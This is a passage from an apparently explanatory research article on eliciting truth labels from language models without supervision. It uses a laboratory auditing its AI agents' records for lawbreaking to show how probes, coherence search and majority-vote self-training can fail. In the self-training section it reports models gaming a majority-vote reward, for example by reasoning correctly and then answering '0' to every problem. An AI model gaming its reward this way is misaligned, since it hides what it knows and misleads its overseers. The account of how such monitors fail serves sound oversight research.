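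Even an AUROC of 0.87 would be hard to use when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records are malicious, and scores for malicious and safe records follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff that catches 80 of the malicious records would also flag about 2,200 safe ones. Reviewers would have to read roughly 29 flagged records for each malicious one, and they might not recognize that it was malicious.

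Imbalance can't explain all of the low scores, because results were already poor on balanced data. The team's blog post attributes them partly to answer length, although the paper reports similar lengths for safe and malicious sequences. Comparing each method's scores with the lengths would show whether the methods were sorting by length anyway, and a laboratory could do this check without labels. The prompt may also have contributed, because it used chat-format markers, which models without chat training may not handle well.

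### Searching for labels in a one-sided set

The variance argument applies to probes. For methods that search for labels, the problem is instead that the correct labeling of a one-sided set looks almost the same as a degenerate labeling.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are unlawful, and the model assigns each of those 10 correct labels a probability of 0.5 given all the other correct labels. If the search labels those 10 records lawful instead, the model might assign each wrong label a probability of 0.99, because every other record is also labeled lawful. (Both probabilities are invented, and the other 990 labels are assumed to be equally predictable either way.) With α = 50, the 10 correct labels contribute 50 × 10 × ln 0.5, or −347, to ICM's score, while the 10 wrong ones contribute only −5, so ICM would label all 1,000 records lawful.

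The contradiction rule doesn't prevent this, because clearing every agent still gives each claim and its denial opposite labels.

*Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a similar mechanism in image classification. Examples of a rare class may lie mostly among examples of other classes, so a model that assigns the whole region to a common class makes few errors overall. The model then misses the rare class, and further training on its own labels can't recover it.

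Bootstrapping can make the opposite mistake, because half the answers in its first few-shot prompt are "true" and half are "false". If every record is lawful, every example labeled guilty in that prompt is mislabeled. These would probably be the records that look most suspicious, and the model would learn from them in the next round. It is unclear how much harm this does, since prompts with random labels worked well on balanced benchmarks.

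### Rebalancing with rough labels

Canavan and colleagues suggest a fix that they didn't test. A weak classifier, such as the model prompted without examples, could give each record a rough label. The laboratory would then train on equal numbers of records with each label.

How well this works depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 records are unlawful, so that truth has a variance of 0.04, and that the rough classifier catches 70 of them:

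| Lawful records wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Unlawful share after rebalancing | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,060 | 3.5% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 169 | 21% | 0.66 |

In the first row, the new set looks balanced according to the rough labels, but more than 96% of it is still lawful. Resampling works well in the second row, where the laboratory already has a classifier that rarely raises false alarms. It cannot help if the records contain no violations.

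Canavan and colleagues warn that their other two challenges could make rebalancing fail. Salient features are the clearer danger. If the rough classifier flags records because they mention large sums, half of the new set will mention them, which gives that feature its maximum possible variance. With the numbers in the first row, truth originally had to shift the activations about 3.1 times as much as large sums did to produce more variance. After rebalancing, the ratio is still 2.7.

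The remaining challenge is questions the model can't answer. A rough classifier that treats unsettled legal questions as violations would put many of them in the flagged group, and a probe might then learn to separate settled cases from unsettled ones.

### What a few correct labels change

Imbalance does much less damage when the rare examples are labeled. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained supervised probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, using many harmless (negative) examples, sometimes thousands, and only a few positive ones. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones raised the average AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty, compared with training on equal numbers. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared.

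The linear probes were trained with a weighted loss, so the few positive examples counted as much in total as the many negative ones. An unsupervised method can't apply such weights because it has no labels to identify the positive examples. The tests were also fairly easy, since Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only examples that the model could already answer correctly, and spam is a simple concept for a modern model. On text messages, which were not in the spam probes' training data, the extra negative examples raised AUROC only slightly and reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

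They also had GPT-4o mini write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating ten or twenty times as many made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated messages, some of which were nearly identical. Tyagi and Heimersheim add that people couldn't easily check the quality of generated examples of misconduct that only an advanced model could produce.

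## Questions the model cannot answer

A balanced training set would still cause trouble if it contained records that the model had no basis for judging. The useful output for such a record is a truth score near the middle, because it tells the laboratory to look further before acting. A model might have no good answer for at least three reasons:

| Reason | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
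| The model lacks the answer | An agent paid a firm that joined a sanctions list after the model's training text ended | The current list |
| The question is ambiguous | An agent recorded a phone call without telling the customer, and the record doesn't say in which country | The missing detail |
| The question is about values | An agent moved a client's savings to a tax haven, which was legal. Was it wrong? | Nothing that everyone would accept |

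Canavan and colleagues use "impossible tasks" to mean questions too difficult or ambiguous for the model to answer decisively. They want a method to give these questions less extreme scores than questions the model can answer. A laboratory still couldn't tell from a middling score whether a question was difficult or ambiguous, so it wouldn't know what to do next. Consulting a sanctions list, for example, won't settle a disagreement about tax havens. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that existing methods for *abstention*, where a model declines to answer, have the same problem because they don't distinguish a defect in the question from a gap in the model's knowledge.

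### Why the methods push towards an answer

CCS applies the same loss function to every record, whether or not the record has an answer. If a probe moves a contrast pair from probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, its loss falls from 0.25 to 0.01. If the probe finds no direction that separates the two halves of an unanswerable pair, its score stays near 0.5. But value questions often have such a direction. A model can usually distinguish a liberal answer from a conservative one, and that difference is enough to produce confident scores.

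CCS also cannot reject both a statement and its negation. Suppose a statement places an invented city in an invented country. A probe that measured how much support the model has for each claim might give both the statement and its negation 0.1. The consistency term would then be 0.64, so training would push one of the two values up.

ICM has only two labels to choose from, and labels that follow a pattern score far better than random ones. The search can therefore raise its score by labeling political claims by their leaning.

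Adding a third label, "indeterminate", would allow the search to give every example that label. The resulting set would be as predictable as the "all true" set, but the contradiction rule wouldn't penalize it, because a claim and its denial can both be indeterminate.

Reinforcement learning can also remove the incentive to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes a reward that includes a penalty for answering. Training compares several sampled responses to the same question and subtracts their average reward. If every response is an answer, the penalty lowers every reward by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. The model gets no signal to abstain until it happens to abstain in one of the samples. The paper's experiments with this reward were inconclusive, and it doesn't claim that the missing signal was the reason.

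### Doubt that a model already has

When a model lacks a fact, it often assigns a lower probability to its answer. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained six small chat models to abstain, using no correctness labels. They averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer to each question. They then fine-tuned the model to say "I'm not sure" on the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its own answer on the rest.

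On Llama 3.1 8B, label-free training reduced the share of the model's answers that were wrong from 44.5% to 16.4%. Training with correctness labels reduced it to 14.9%, a difference within the noise. Both methods made the model answer far fewer questions, and the label-free model answered 38% of them. The comparison relied partly on labels, because Asaria and colleagues set the amount of abstention to match the model trained with labels. A laboratory without labels would have to choose that amount some other way.

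The method fails on facts that the model gets wrong with confidence. Asaria and colleagues report confident wrong answers on 36% of all questions. That figure evidently comes from a looser setting, since in the matched comparison every model answered less than 8% of all questions incorrectly. Training on these answers teaches the model to repeat its mistakes. A value question might not trigger the signal, because a model can be very sure how a political text continues.

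Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also found evidence in the activations of 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They built datasets of true statements, false statements and statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained to separate true from false often classified the invented statements as one or the other with confidence, even with an added procedure that allowed a third output, "neither". These probes were trained with correct labels for the true and false statements, so a lack of supervision doesn't explain the failure.

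A probe trained with three kinds of label did much better. It found a separate signal for "neither", and its directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites. This is a problem for methods like CCS, which assume a single scale from false to true. But the invented names may make the task too easy. A probe could detect that "Staakess" is a made-up word without detecting that the model lacks knowledge, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their substitutes for unknown facts need further validation. They also point out that a score of 0.5 from an ordinary probe can mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe is bad at reading it.

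*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that models which reason before answering often show signs of recognizing that a question has no answer but answer it anyway. If so, the models already have some of the uncertainty missing from their answers, and a method might be able to elicit it, though the methods described so far were not designed to.

### Mixing math with politics

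Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to test whether elicitation methods are confident only on questions that have answers. They combined solutions to GSM8K math problems with political statements typical of American liberals or conservatives. They used GPT-4o mini to write a question for each statement to answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and to ensure that the answers contained only claims nobody could objectively mark right or wrong. Both kinds of item used the same prompt, with a question and a claim followed by "I think this claim is".

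Correct solutions should get high truth scores, incorrect solutions low ones, and political claims something in between. AUROC measures how well a method ranks the math solutions. To measure whether it is more decisive about math than about politics, Canavan and colleagues define *relative confidence*. Let G be the truth scores on the math solutions, P the scores on the political claims, and X an equal mixture of the two:

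relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)  
Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μG − μP)²

μG and μP are the average scores of the two groups. The mixture's average lies halfway between them, so each group sits half the gap away from it, and squaring half the gap gives the factor of ¼. Three invented cases show how the measure behaves:

| Var(G) | Var(P) | Gap between averages | Relative confidence | Meaning |
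|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 2 / 2.125 = 0.94 | Decisive on math, near the middle on politics |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.50 | The same distribution of scores for both |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 / 10 = 0.05 | Math and politics in two separate clumps |

The measure doesn't depend on the overall scale, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. It also doesn't reflect whether the math scores are right, so it needs to be used with AUROC. It works only if the math solutions include both correct and incorrect ones, because a method that confidently gave the same high score to a set of correct solutions would have a Var(G) of zero. Canavan and colleagues avoided this by including one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. A laboratory would need to know which of its own records have answers before it could compute the measure on them.

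Some methods reached an AUROC of over 0.8 on the math, but every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the two groups have the same average, a relative confidence of 60% means that Var(G) is 1.5 times Var(P), so the math scores are spread only about 22% more widely than the political ones.

### Three ways to fail

CCS separated math from politics. It could do this because it subtracts the average "Yes" half and the average "No" half of the whole mixture, rather than computing averages for each topic. Suppose that along some direction the difference between the "Yes" and "No" halves averages 5 for math and −1 for politics (these numbers are invented). The overall average is 2, so after the subtraction the differences average +3 and −3, which are 6 apart, as in the last row of the table. A probe along that direction would label every math solution true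 and every political claim false, whether or not the labels were correct. Its loss would be low because its answers would be consistent and confident.

Cluster normalization, which subtracts averages within groups of similar pairs, seems well suited to this failure because math and politics should be easy to tell apart. Canavan and colleagues don't report trying it on this mixture. It probably wouldn't fix the political scores, though, because liberal and conservative claims would still differ within their group.

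Another method combined many PCA directions and weighted them by their performance on easy labeled examples. Its main weakness was that it ranked the math solutions less well.

Bootstrapped prompting ranked the math solutions well but was overconfident about politics. Canavan and colleagues write in their blog post that it classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A search for coherent labels should be expected to do this when the answers fall into two well-defined camps. Labeling all the conservative answers correct would have been just as coherent, so something other than coherence must have determined which side was chosen. The model may have started with a slight liberal lean. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier studies had found left-liberal leanings when they gave language models political questionnaires.

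A developer who tested bootstrapping only on math would see the good AUROC and none of this.

### How artificial the test is

Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture isn't realistic and that the large difference between the two sources led some methods to sort items by source. In the laboratory's records, settled and unsettled cases would look much more alike. CCS may therefore have failed this test partly because of the dataset. Bootstrapping's failure is harder to dismiss, because it handled the math properly and still treated opinions as facts.

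The obvious difference between the sources could also have made the test easier. A method that detected it could have given all the political claims middling scores, but no unsupervised method did. A supervised probe trained to score political claims at 0.5 performed well. It may have learned to recognize politics rather than uncertainty. If so, it would do worse on records where nothing in the text marks a case as unsettled.

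The prompt also makes a confident score on a political opinion hard to call a factual mistake. A person who completes "I think this claim is" with "true" may just mean "I agree". The model isn't asked whether the claim has an objective answer, but the same is true of the laboratory's own question, "Did the agent break the law?"

The test covers only value questions. Canavan and colleagues also intend it as an analogy for questions that are too hard, but a model may handle missing facts differently from matters of opinion. The results of Asaria and colleagues suggest that it does, at least for short factual questions, where low probabilities often accompany wrong answers. A better test would mix answerable and unanswerable questions on the same subject, such as questions about court cases decided before and after the model's training text ends.

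### Coherence as a guide to morality

Some researchers apply coherence methods to values on purpose. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used ICM to label moral judgments with four base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset was a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments on everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate with every model and beat those from chat models prompted with many human-labeled examples.

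A second dataset, ETHICS, divides moral questions by the kind of reasoning they involve. The accuracy of the base models rose in every category, but much less for utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant:

| Category | Model | Unaided | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday morality | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
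| Utilitarian | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weak utilitarian results to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The examples suggest another reason, which is that the answers may depend on taste. One item is about whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek was more pleasant because a little brother giggled or because it tired him out for a nap. If such answers depend on taste, knowing one is little help in predicting the next, and ICM relies on predicting each label from the others.

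The high scores show that ICM can recover moral judgments on which people agree. ETHICS includes only items on which annotators largely agreed (four out of five, for example), so it leaves out most questions that have no agreed answer. The annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Norm Bank is intended as a record of what participants thought, not a standard for how to behave.

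Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements, which combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. A model fails on a statement if it denies the right. Unaided base models failed 12% of the time, chat models 10% and ICM 4%. Some of ICM's improvement could come from a tendency to give every statement the same label, rather than from better moral judgment. The statements, as described, all affirm a right, so the correct label is always "true". Mutual predictability favors uniform labels, and the contradiction rule does little to prevent them when the set contains no denials. A fairer test would add false statements, such as claims that some group has a right to other people's property.

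Each right appears once as "should have" and once as "have", and the "have" wording is also ambiguous. An answer that poor people do not *have* the right to own property may reflect prejudice, or it may describe countries where the law is unjust, but the benchmark counts it as bias either way. All the models failed less often on the "should have" wording.

### Matching a survey and being right

Mahbub and colleagues handle disagreement differently, by naming a group of people in the prompt. A typical claim is that the majority of people from Brazil would answer a question about women's equal rights with "Should". This turns a question about values into a factual one about Brazilians, which has an answer, though the model may not know it.

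On GlobalOpinionQA, the international survey, ICM's labels performed about as well as golden labels (71.7% against 71.2%), while the chat model without examples reached 63.9%. These are averages, and the gain over the chat model varied widely between countries. It was substantial for Turkey and Jordan, not significant for Nigeria and Russia, and negative for Brazil.

Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method works less well for groups that are underrepresented in the training text. That is plausible for Nigeria, but it isn't obvious why the text would cover Jordan better than Russia. Label accuracy doesn't explain the difference between those two countries either, since ICM's labels were about 79% accurate for both.

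ICM labeled every question even for the countries where it did badly, and the labels themselves gave no sign that the model had less knowledge of those countries. The predictability of individual labels was more informative. It identified the questions where a few correct answers most improved the results for Nigeria, so ICM's scores contain some usable information about the model's uncertainty.

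Matching the survey is also a fairly coarse measure of success. The golden label is the most common answer, so a country split 51 to 49 gets the same label as one split 95 to 5. Some questions have three options. If a country splits 40, 35 and 25, the claim that "the majority" would choose the first option counts as true, even though it is false as worded. Mahbub and colleagues compare predicted and actual distributions of opinion in a separate analysis, but the 71.7% figure doesn't take those distributions into account.

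Even a perfect match would only show that the model is right about what people think. Suppose most people surveyed in some country said that women should not have equal rights. A model that predicted this would be correct on GlobalOpinionQA. If someone removed the country from the prompt and kept the label, the same answer would fail the human rights test that Alizadeh and colleagues used. Because the two benchmarks measure different things, a good score on one is no evidence about the other.

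Mahbub and colleagues defend coherence by appealing to *reflective equilibrium*, the idea from moral philosophy that people should adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. On this view, values are justified by how well they support one another, and there may be no independent set of correct answers to check them against. This is a respectable position in ethics, and it gives more reason to trust coherence on questions of value than on factual questions about money laundering.

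A person who seeks reflective equilibrium starts from convictions they hold and can reject a conclusion they find monstrous, whereas ICM starts from patterns in text and stops when the labels fit together. Liberals and conservatives could each reach an equilibrium, and ICM can produce coherent labels for either. If a laboratory asked only whether its agents had "behaved wrongly", without saying by whose standard, it could get the verdicts of whichever group the model can predict most easily.

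## How self-training can entrench errors

Once the laboratory had labels for its records, it would train a classifier on them. It could then use the classifier to relabel the records, train on the new labels, and repeat. ICM fixes its labels before training, and bootstrapping usually stops after a round or two, but reinforcement learning can repeat this loop hundreds of times. Each round starts from the answers of the model as updated in the previous round.

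### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A *majority-vote reward* is a training reward that an answer earns by matching the model's own most common answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used it on math problems as follows:

1. Draw a batch of problems without their answers (16 at a time).
2. Have the current model write several solutions to each one (32).
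3. Find the most common final answer to each problem.
4. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 if it doesn't.
5. Update the model so that rewarded solutions become more likely, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

*Confidence rewards* score each solution by how sure the model was while writing it, rather than by a vote. One version averages the log-probabilities of the tokens, and another multiplies their probabilities. A third rewards low *entropy*, meaning that at each step the model put most of its probability on a few possible tokens. All of these rewards rest on the assumption that the answers a model favors tend to be right.

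### One question, two answers, three votes

Suppose the model judges one record as lawful or unlawful and is right with probability p. Training samples three verdicts and takes the majority, which is right if all three verdicts are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 60%, the majority is right 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%, of the time. If p is 40%, it is right 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, of the time. At 50%, the majority is also right half the time. So the vote amplifies the model's existing tendency, and training on it pushes p away from one half.

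Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out the push exactly for a simple form of reinforcement learning. The average change in the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), is proportional to

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor, 2p − 1, is the difference between a right verdict's chance of earning the reward and a wrong verdict's. A right verdict earns it unless the other two are both wrong, so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)². A wrong verdict earns it unless the other two are both right, so its chance is 1 − p². F is +0.048 at 60%, −0.048 at 40% and zero at 50%. It also shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1, but it stays negative everywhere between 0 and 50% and positive everywhere between 50% and 1, so the reward never corrects a confident mistake.

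A confidence reward behaves the same way. If the reward is the log-probability of the chosen verdict, the average push is p(1 − p) × ln(p / (1 − p)), which is about +0.097 when p is 60% and −0.097 when p is 40%.

In the next example, the model is right 60% of the time on seven out of ten training records and 40% of the time on the other three. To keep the arithmetic simple, each round of training here moves p all the way to the chance that the majority is right. Real updates are much smaller but move p in the same direction. The last column gives the average reward, the share of verdicts that match the majority.

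| Round | p on 70% of records | p on 30% of records | Mean accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 35.2% | 55.9% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 28.4% | 58.6% | 79.6% |
| 3 | 80.3% | 19.7% | 62.1% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 89.9% | 10.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 69.9% | 99.8% |

Accuracy rises by 16 points, which would look like a success on any benchmark, but the model now gives the wrong verdict on 30% of the records almost every time. Before training, the laboratory could have seen from the 40–60 split in verdicts on those records that it needed to look further, and it no longer has that warning.

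The reward doesn't measure how much of the set the model gets wrong. If 70% of the records were instead in the group where the model starts at 40% accuracy, overall accuracy would fall from 46% to 30%, but the reward column would be the same.

The gain is also smaller than it looks. If a laboratory took the untrained model's more probable verdict on each record instead of sampling, it would already be right on 70% of the records. Training on each question separately would not raise this figure, so any improvement beyond 70% has to come from how training on one question changes the model's answers to others.

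In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) If the most common answer to a question never changes during training, and each update makes it more probable, then its probability converges to 1 whether or not it is right. They also trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on 25 math problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer. On the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

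### The same answer to everything

According to this arithmetic, accuracy should level off once every question has settled. But in long training runs, accuracy has often peaked and then dropped, a failure called *collapse*.

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems. At its best, the trained model was roughly twice as accurate as the base model on competition problems outside the training data. When trained on two of the sets, it essentially matched a model trained on the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 competition problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. The reward jumped as accuracy fell. After the collapse, the model responded to almost every problem with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer.

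The reward permits this because it only compares solutions to the same problem, so it doesn't penalize a model for giving every problem the same answer. If a model always answers "0", every solution matches the majority and earns the maximum reward of 1, the same as if the model had solved every problem correctly. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of how a model could exploit a majority-vote reward. As with the theorems about CCS, the existence of such a strategy doesn't mean that training will find it.

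But training can reach it, as the collapse on DAPO shows. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model, trained on math by majority vote, that reasoned correctly and then put "0" in the answer box.

That case is especially bad for elicitation. The model could still do the work, and training had taught it not to report the result.

He et al. compared five rewards on the same model and the DAPO problems, and found other ways that confidence rewards can fail. Rewarding the product of token probabilities favors short answers. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, while two tokens at 0.7 each have a product of 0.49, so the shorter text earns more even though the model is less certain of each token. Rewards based on average entropy led the model to repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and one of the confidence rewards degraded more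 slowly.

He et al. also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 updates, while a version that had already learned from worked examples improved for a while before collapsing. The base model's quick collapse is a bad sign for unsupervised elicitation, which usually starts from such a model.

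Stopping near the peak would avoid the worst of it. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, but the laboratory has no such answers for its hard records. In a separate paper, He and colleagues propose a related diagnostic, the number of updates before a model collapses, which predicted how much seven models would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. Measuring it requires correct answers, although they describe it as needing none, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones.

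*Co-rewarding* tries to make the vote harder to exploit by rewarding a solution for matching the most common answer to a rephrased version of the problem. Its training runs were more stable than those with ordinary voting. But a model that answers "0" to every problem still earns the full reward, because its answers to the original and rephrased versions match.

### Why more questions can make collapse more likely

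He et al. found that more training data can make a model less reliable when it is trained with majority-vote rewards, although more data usually helps. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward kept rising while the answers got worse. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems from three random seeds, and training never collapsed with 32 problems but always did with 512. They did not test any sizes between 128 and 512.

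Repetition can't explain this, because the safer training run repeated its problems more. Over 600 updates, the model saw each problem about 150 times in the set of 128 and fewer than 40 times in the set of 512. He et al. think that a model can fit a few problems with small local changes, while a large set forces a broad change in its behavior. In support of this, they found that models moved about twice as far from their starting point when trained on 512 problems as when trained on 32.

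Ding offers a more precise explanation. In his model, every problem has two possible answers, "+" and "−", and its log-odds are the sum of two parts:

log-odds of problem i = uᵢ + λv

The number uᵢ is specific to problem i, while v is shared by all the problems and represents anything that shifts every answer the same way, such as a general preference for "+". The weight λ sets how strongly v affects each problem.

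Suppose the chance of "+" is 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half. Their pushes on v are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. If random sampling then raises v a little, the chances become about 65% and 45%, and the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. These no longer cancel, so v rises further, which increases the imbalance.

This feedback operates only while the model is undecided on the problems, with answer probabilities roughly between 21% and 79%. Outside that range, a further shift towards "+" weakens the push from the problems that already favor it, and the shared bias fades. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model becomes confident in its answer to each problem before the shared bias overwhelms it. With N problems, each problem's own number receives only 1/N of the training, while v receives some from every problem, so a larger set slows the change in the individual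 numbers but not in v.

In Ding's simulations, one typical setting had a threshold of about 536 problems. Above it, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. The threshold is close to the number He and colleagues found, but the match means little because Ding chose the coupling strength, and other choices moved the threshold anywhere from 60 to 5,750.

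Ding then tested the idea on a small neural network that took six digits and predicted whether the first three had the larger sum. An ordinary version of the network often collapsed, and did so more often with larger training sets. A version built to rule out any shared preference for "+" never collapsed, but the collapses returned when he added a shared preference back. This is good causal evidence for the mechanism in this network. However, his best method for forecasting which runs would collapse was right in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. He did not test a pretrained language model.

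Rewarding the small network for using both answers equally often across a batch stopped it from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network learned some other rule that split the inputs evenly but was unrelated to the sums.

Rewarding balance could also cause direct harm in the laboratory's case. If 99% of its records are lawful, the reward pushes the classifier to call half of them unlawful. Without the reward, the shared bias can grow even if there is no random noise to start it. With 99 records leaning towards "lawful" at 60% and one leaning the other way, the average push on v is +0.047. The classifier could then clear every agent and still be 99% accurate, so measuring its accuracy would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

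### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Given these dynamics, majority-vote training works surprisingly well before it collapses. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that considering one question at a time misses the main effect, because a model updates on a whole batch at once and uses the same weights for every problem. In their measurements, almost all of the change in the model's output on a problem came from the rest of the batch, and less than 1% came from the problem's own label.

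A wrong label matters mainly if other wrong labels push the model in the same direction. Each label's effect can be pictured as an arrow of length 1. A hundred arrows in random directions add up to an arrow of length about 10, while a hundred pointing the same way add up to one of length 100. If correct labels share a direction and errors don't, the correct labels outweigh the errors in a large enough batch, even if most labels are wrong.

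Wilson and colleagues compared the update from majority-vote rewards with the update from correct answers on five models. They measured the angle between the two by its cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. They corrected for the noise in which problems happened to be in the batch, which is why an estimate can slightly exceed 1. On every model, the result was 1 within the margin of error. They then corrupted the correct rewards in two ways on Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

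| Source of rewards | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct rewards, some flipped by a rule about length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct rewards, more flipped by the same rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones. These flips ruined the direction, although the same share of random flips did not damage it.

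The shared update can also correct answers that the vote got wrong. Wilson et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base by majority vote for 20 updates and tested it on 134 hard problems outside the training run. Before training, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 of them. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. He et al. chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong and trained a model on them. The model still improved on other problems, but it became certain of its wrong answers to those 32. That may not matter to someone who wants a better math model, but it matters to the laboratory, which wants verdicts on the same records it trains on.

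The comparison with the correct update supports majority voting, but it left out problems on which every sampled solution was right or every one was wrong, because correct answers give no signal there. This removed 92 of the 256 problems in the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base. When a model's answers to a problem are all wrong but not all the same, majority voting still rewards the most common mistake. Such problems are likely to be the furthest beyond the model's ability, and the measured cosines don't cover them.

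Small differences also add up over successive updates. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was right on 74.7% of a 500-problem benchmark. After 20 updates, this rose to 77.2% with majority-vote training and 84.5% with training on correct answers. The errors from successive updates were only slightly related, and they accumulated slightly faster than random errors would.

These findings are compatible with the collapses. The run covered about 5,000 problems, whereas Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 by the time it peaked on DAPO. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differed. Wilson and colleagues measured the early phase, in which errors mostly cancel, and Ding analyzes how a small shared bias could grow from there. In both accounts, the danger comes from what the errors have in common, not from how many there are.

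The laboratory is therefore in a worse position than the good math results suggest. If its model makes scattered mistakes about unusual records, they may cancel out during training. But if the model treats split payments as innocent, as the laboratory's reviewers do, every record with a split payment pushes the weights toward the same error. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where misconceptions are widely shared.

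### Checking the vote with a proof

Outside information can stop a model from reinforcing its own errors if that information doesn't depend on what the model already believes. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to nominate an answer. A separate system then translates the problem and the nominated answer into the formal language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts one, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Only one answer per problem needs checking, which limits the computation required.

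Suppose five of eight solutions give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. If a search finds a proof that 12 is right, those five solutions get a reward. If it doesn't, a fallback rule penalizes the majority answer and favors the more popular of the remaining answers. With the penalty strength set to 1 (an invented value), each 12 gets −0.23, each 15 gets +0.49 and the 9 gets +0.18.

The rule stops a popular but unproven answer from reinforcing itself, and a model that answered "0" to everything would lose its reward on most problems. But a failed proof search doesn't show that the answer is wrong. If 12 was right and the prover ran out of time, this update pushes the model towards 15. Such cases can't have done too much damage, because Chen and colleagues report that the method beat other label-free rewards on math with three models and roughly matched training on correct answers.

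The guarantee also depends on translating the problem faithfully into a formal statement. The proof establishes only the formal statement, so Lean may certify a wrong answer if that statement differs from the original problem. Chen and colleagues explicitly require faithful translation and say that translation errors mostly prevent an answer from being certified.

For the law-breaking classifier, the main obstacle is translating the question into formal terms. A program could check whether transfers in a month exceeded a reporting threshold. But before it could prove that the transfers were laundering, someone would have to formalize intent, ownership and the relevant law, which would require making the judgments that the laboratory wanted the model to make.

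He and colleagues tested a weaker check that needs no formal language. The model solved puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a given number, then judged whether its own expression was correct. Such expressions are hard to find but easy to evaluate. Reward accuracy dropped around update 200, as the model began to exploit its own checking, and then recovered. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. The laundering record has no comparable shortcut, because checking a verdict is about as hard as reaching it.

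### Asking a second model

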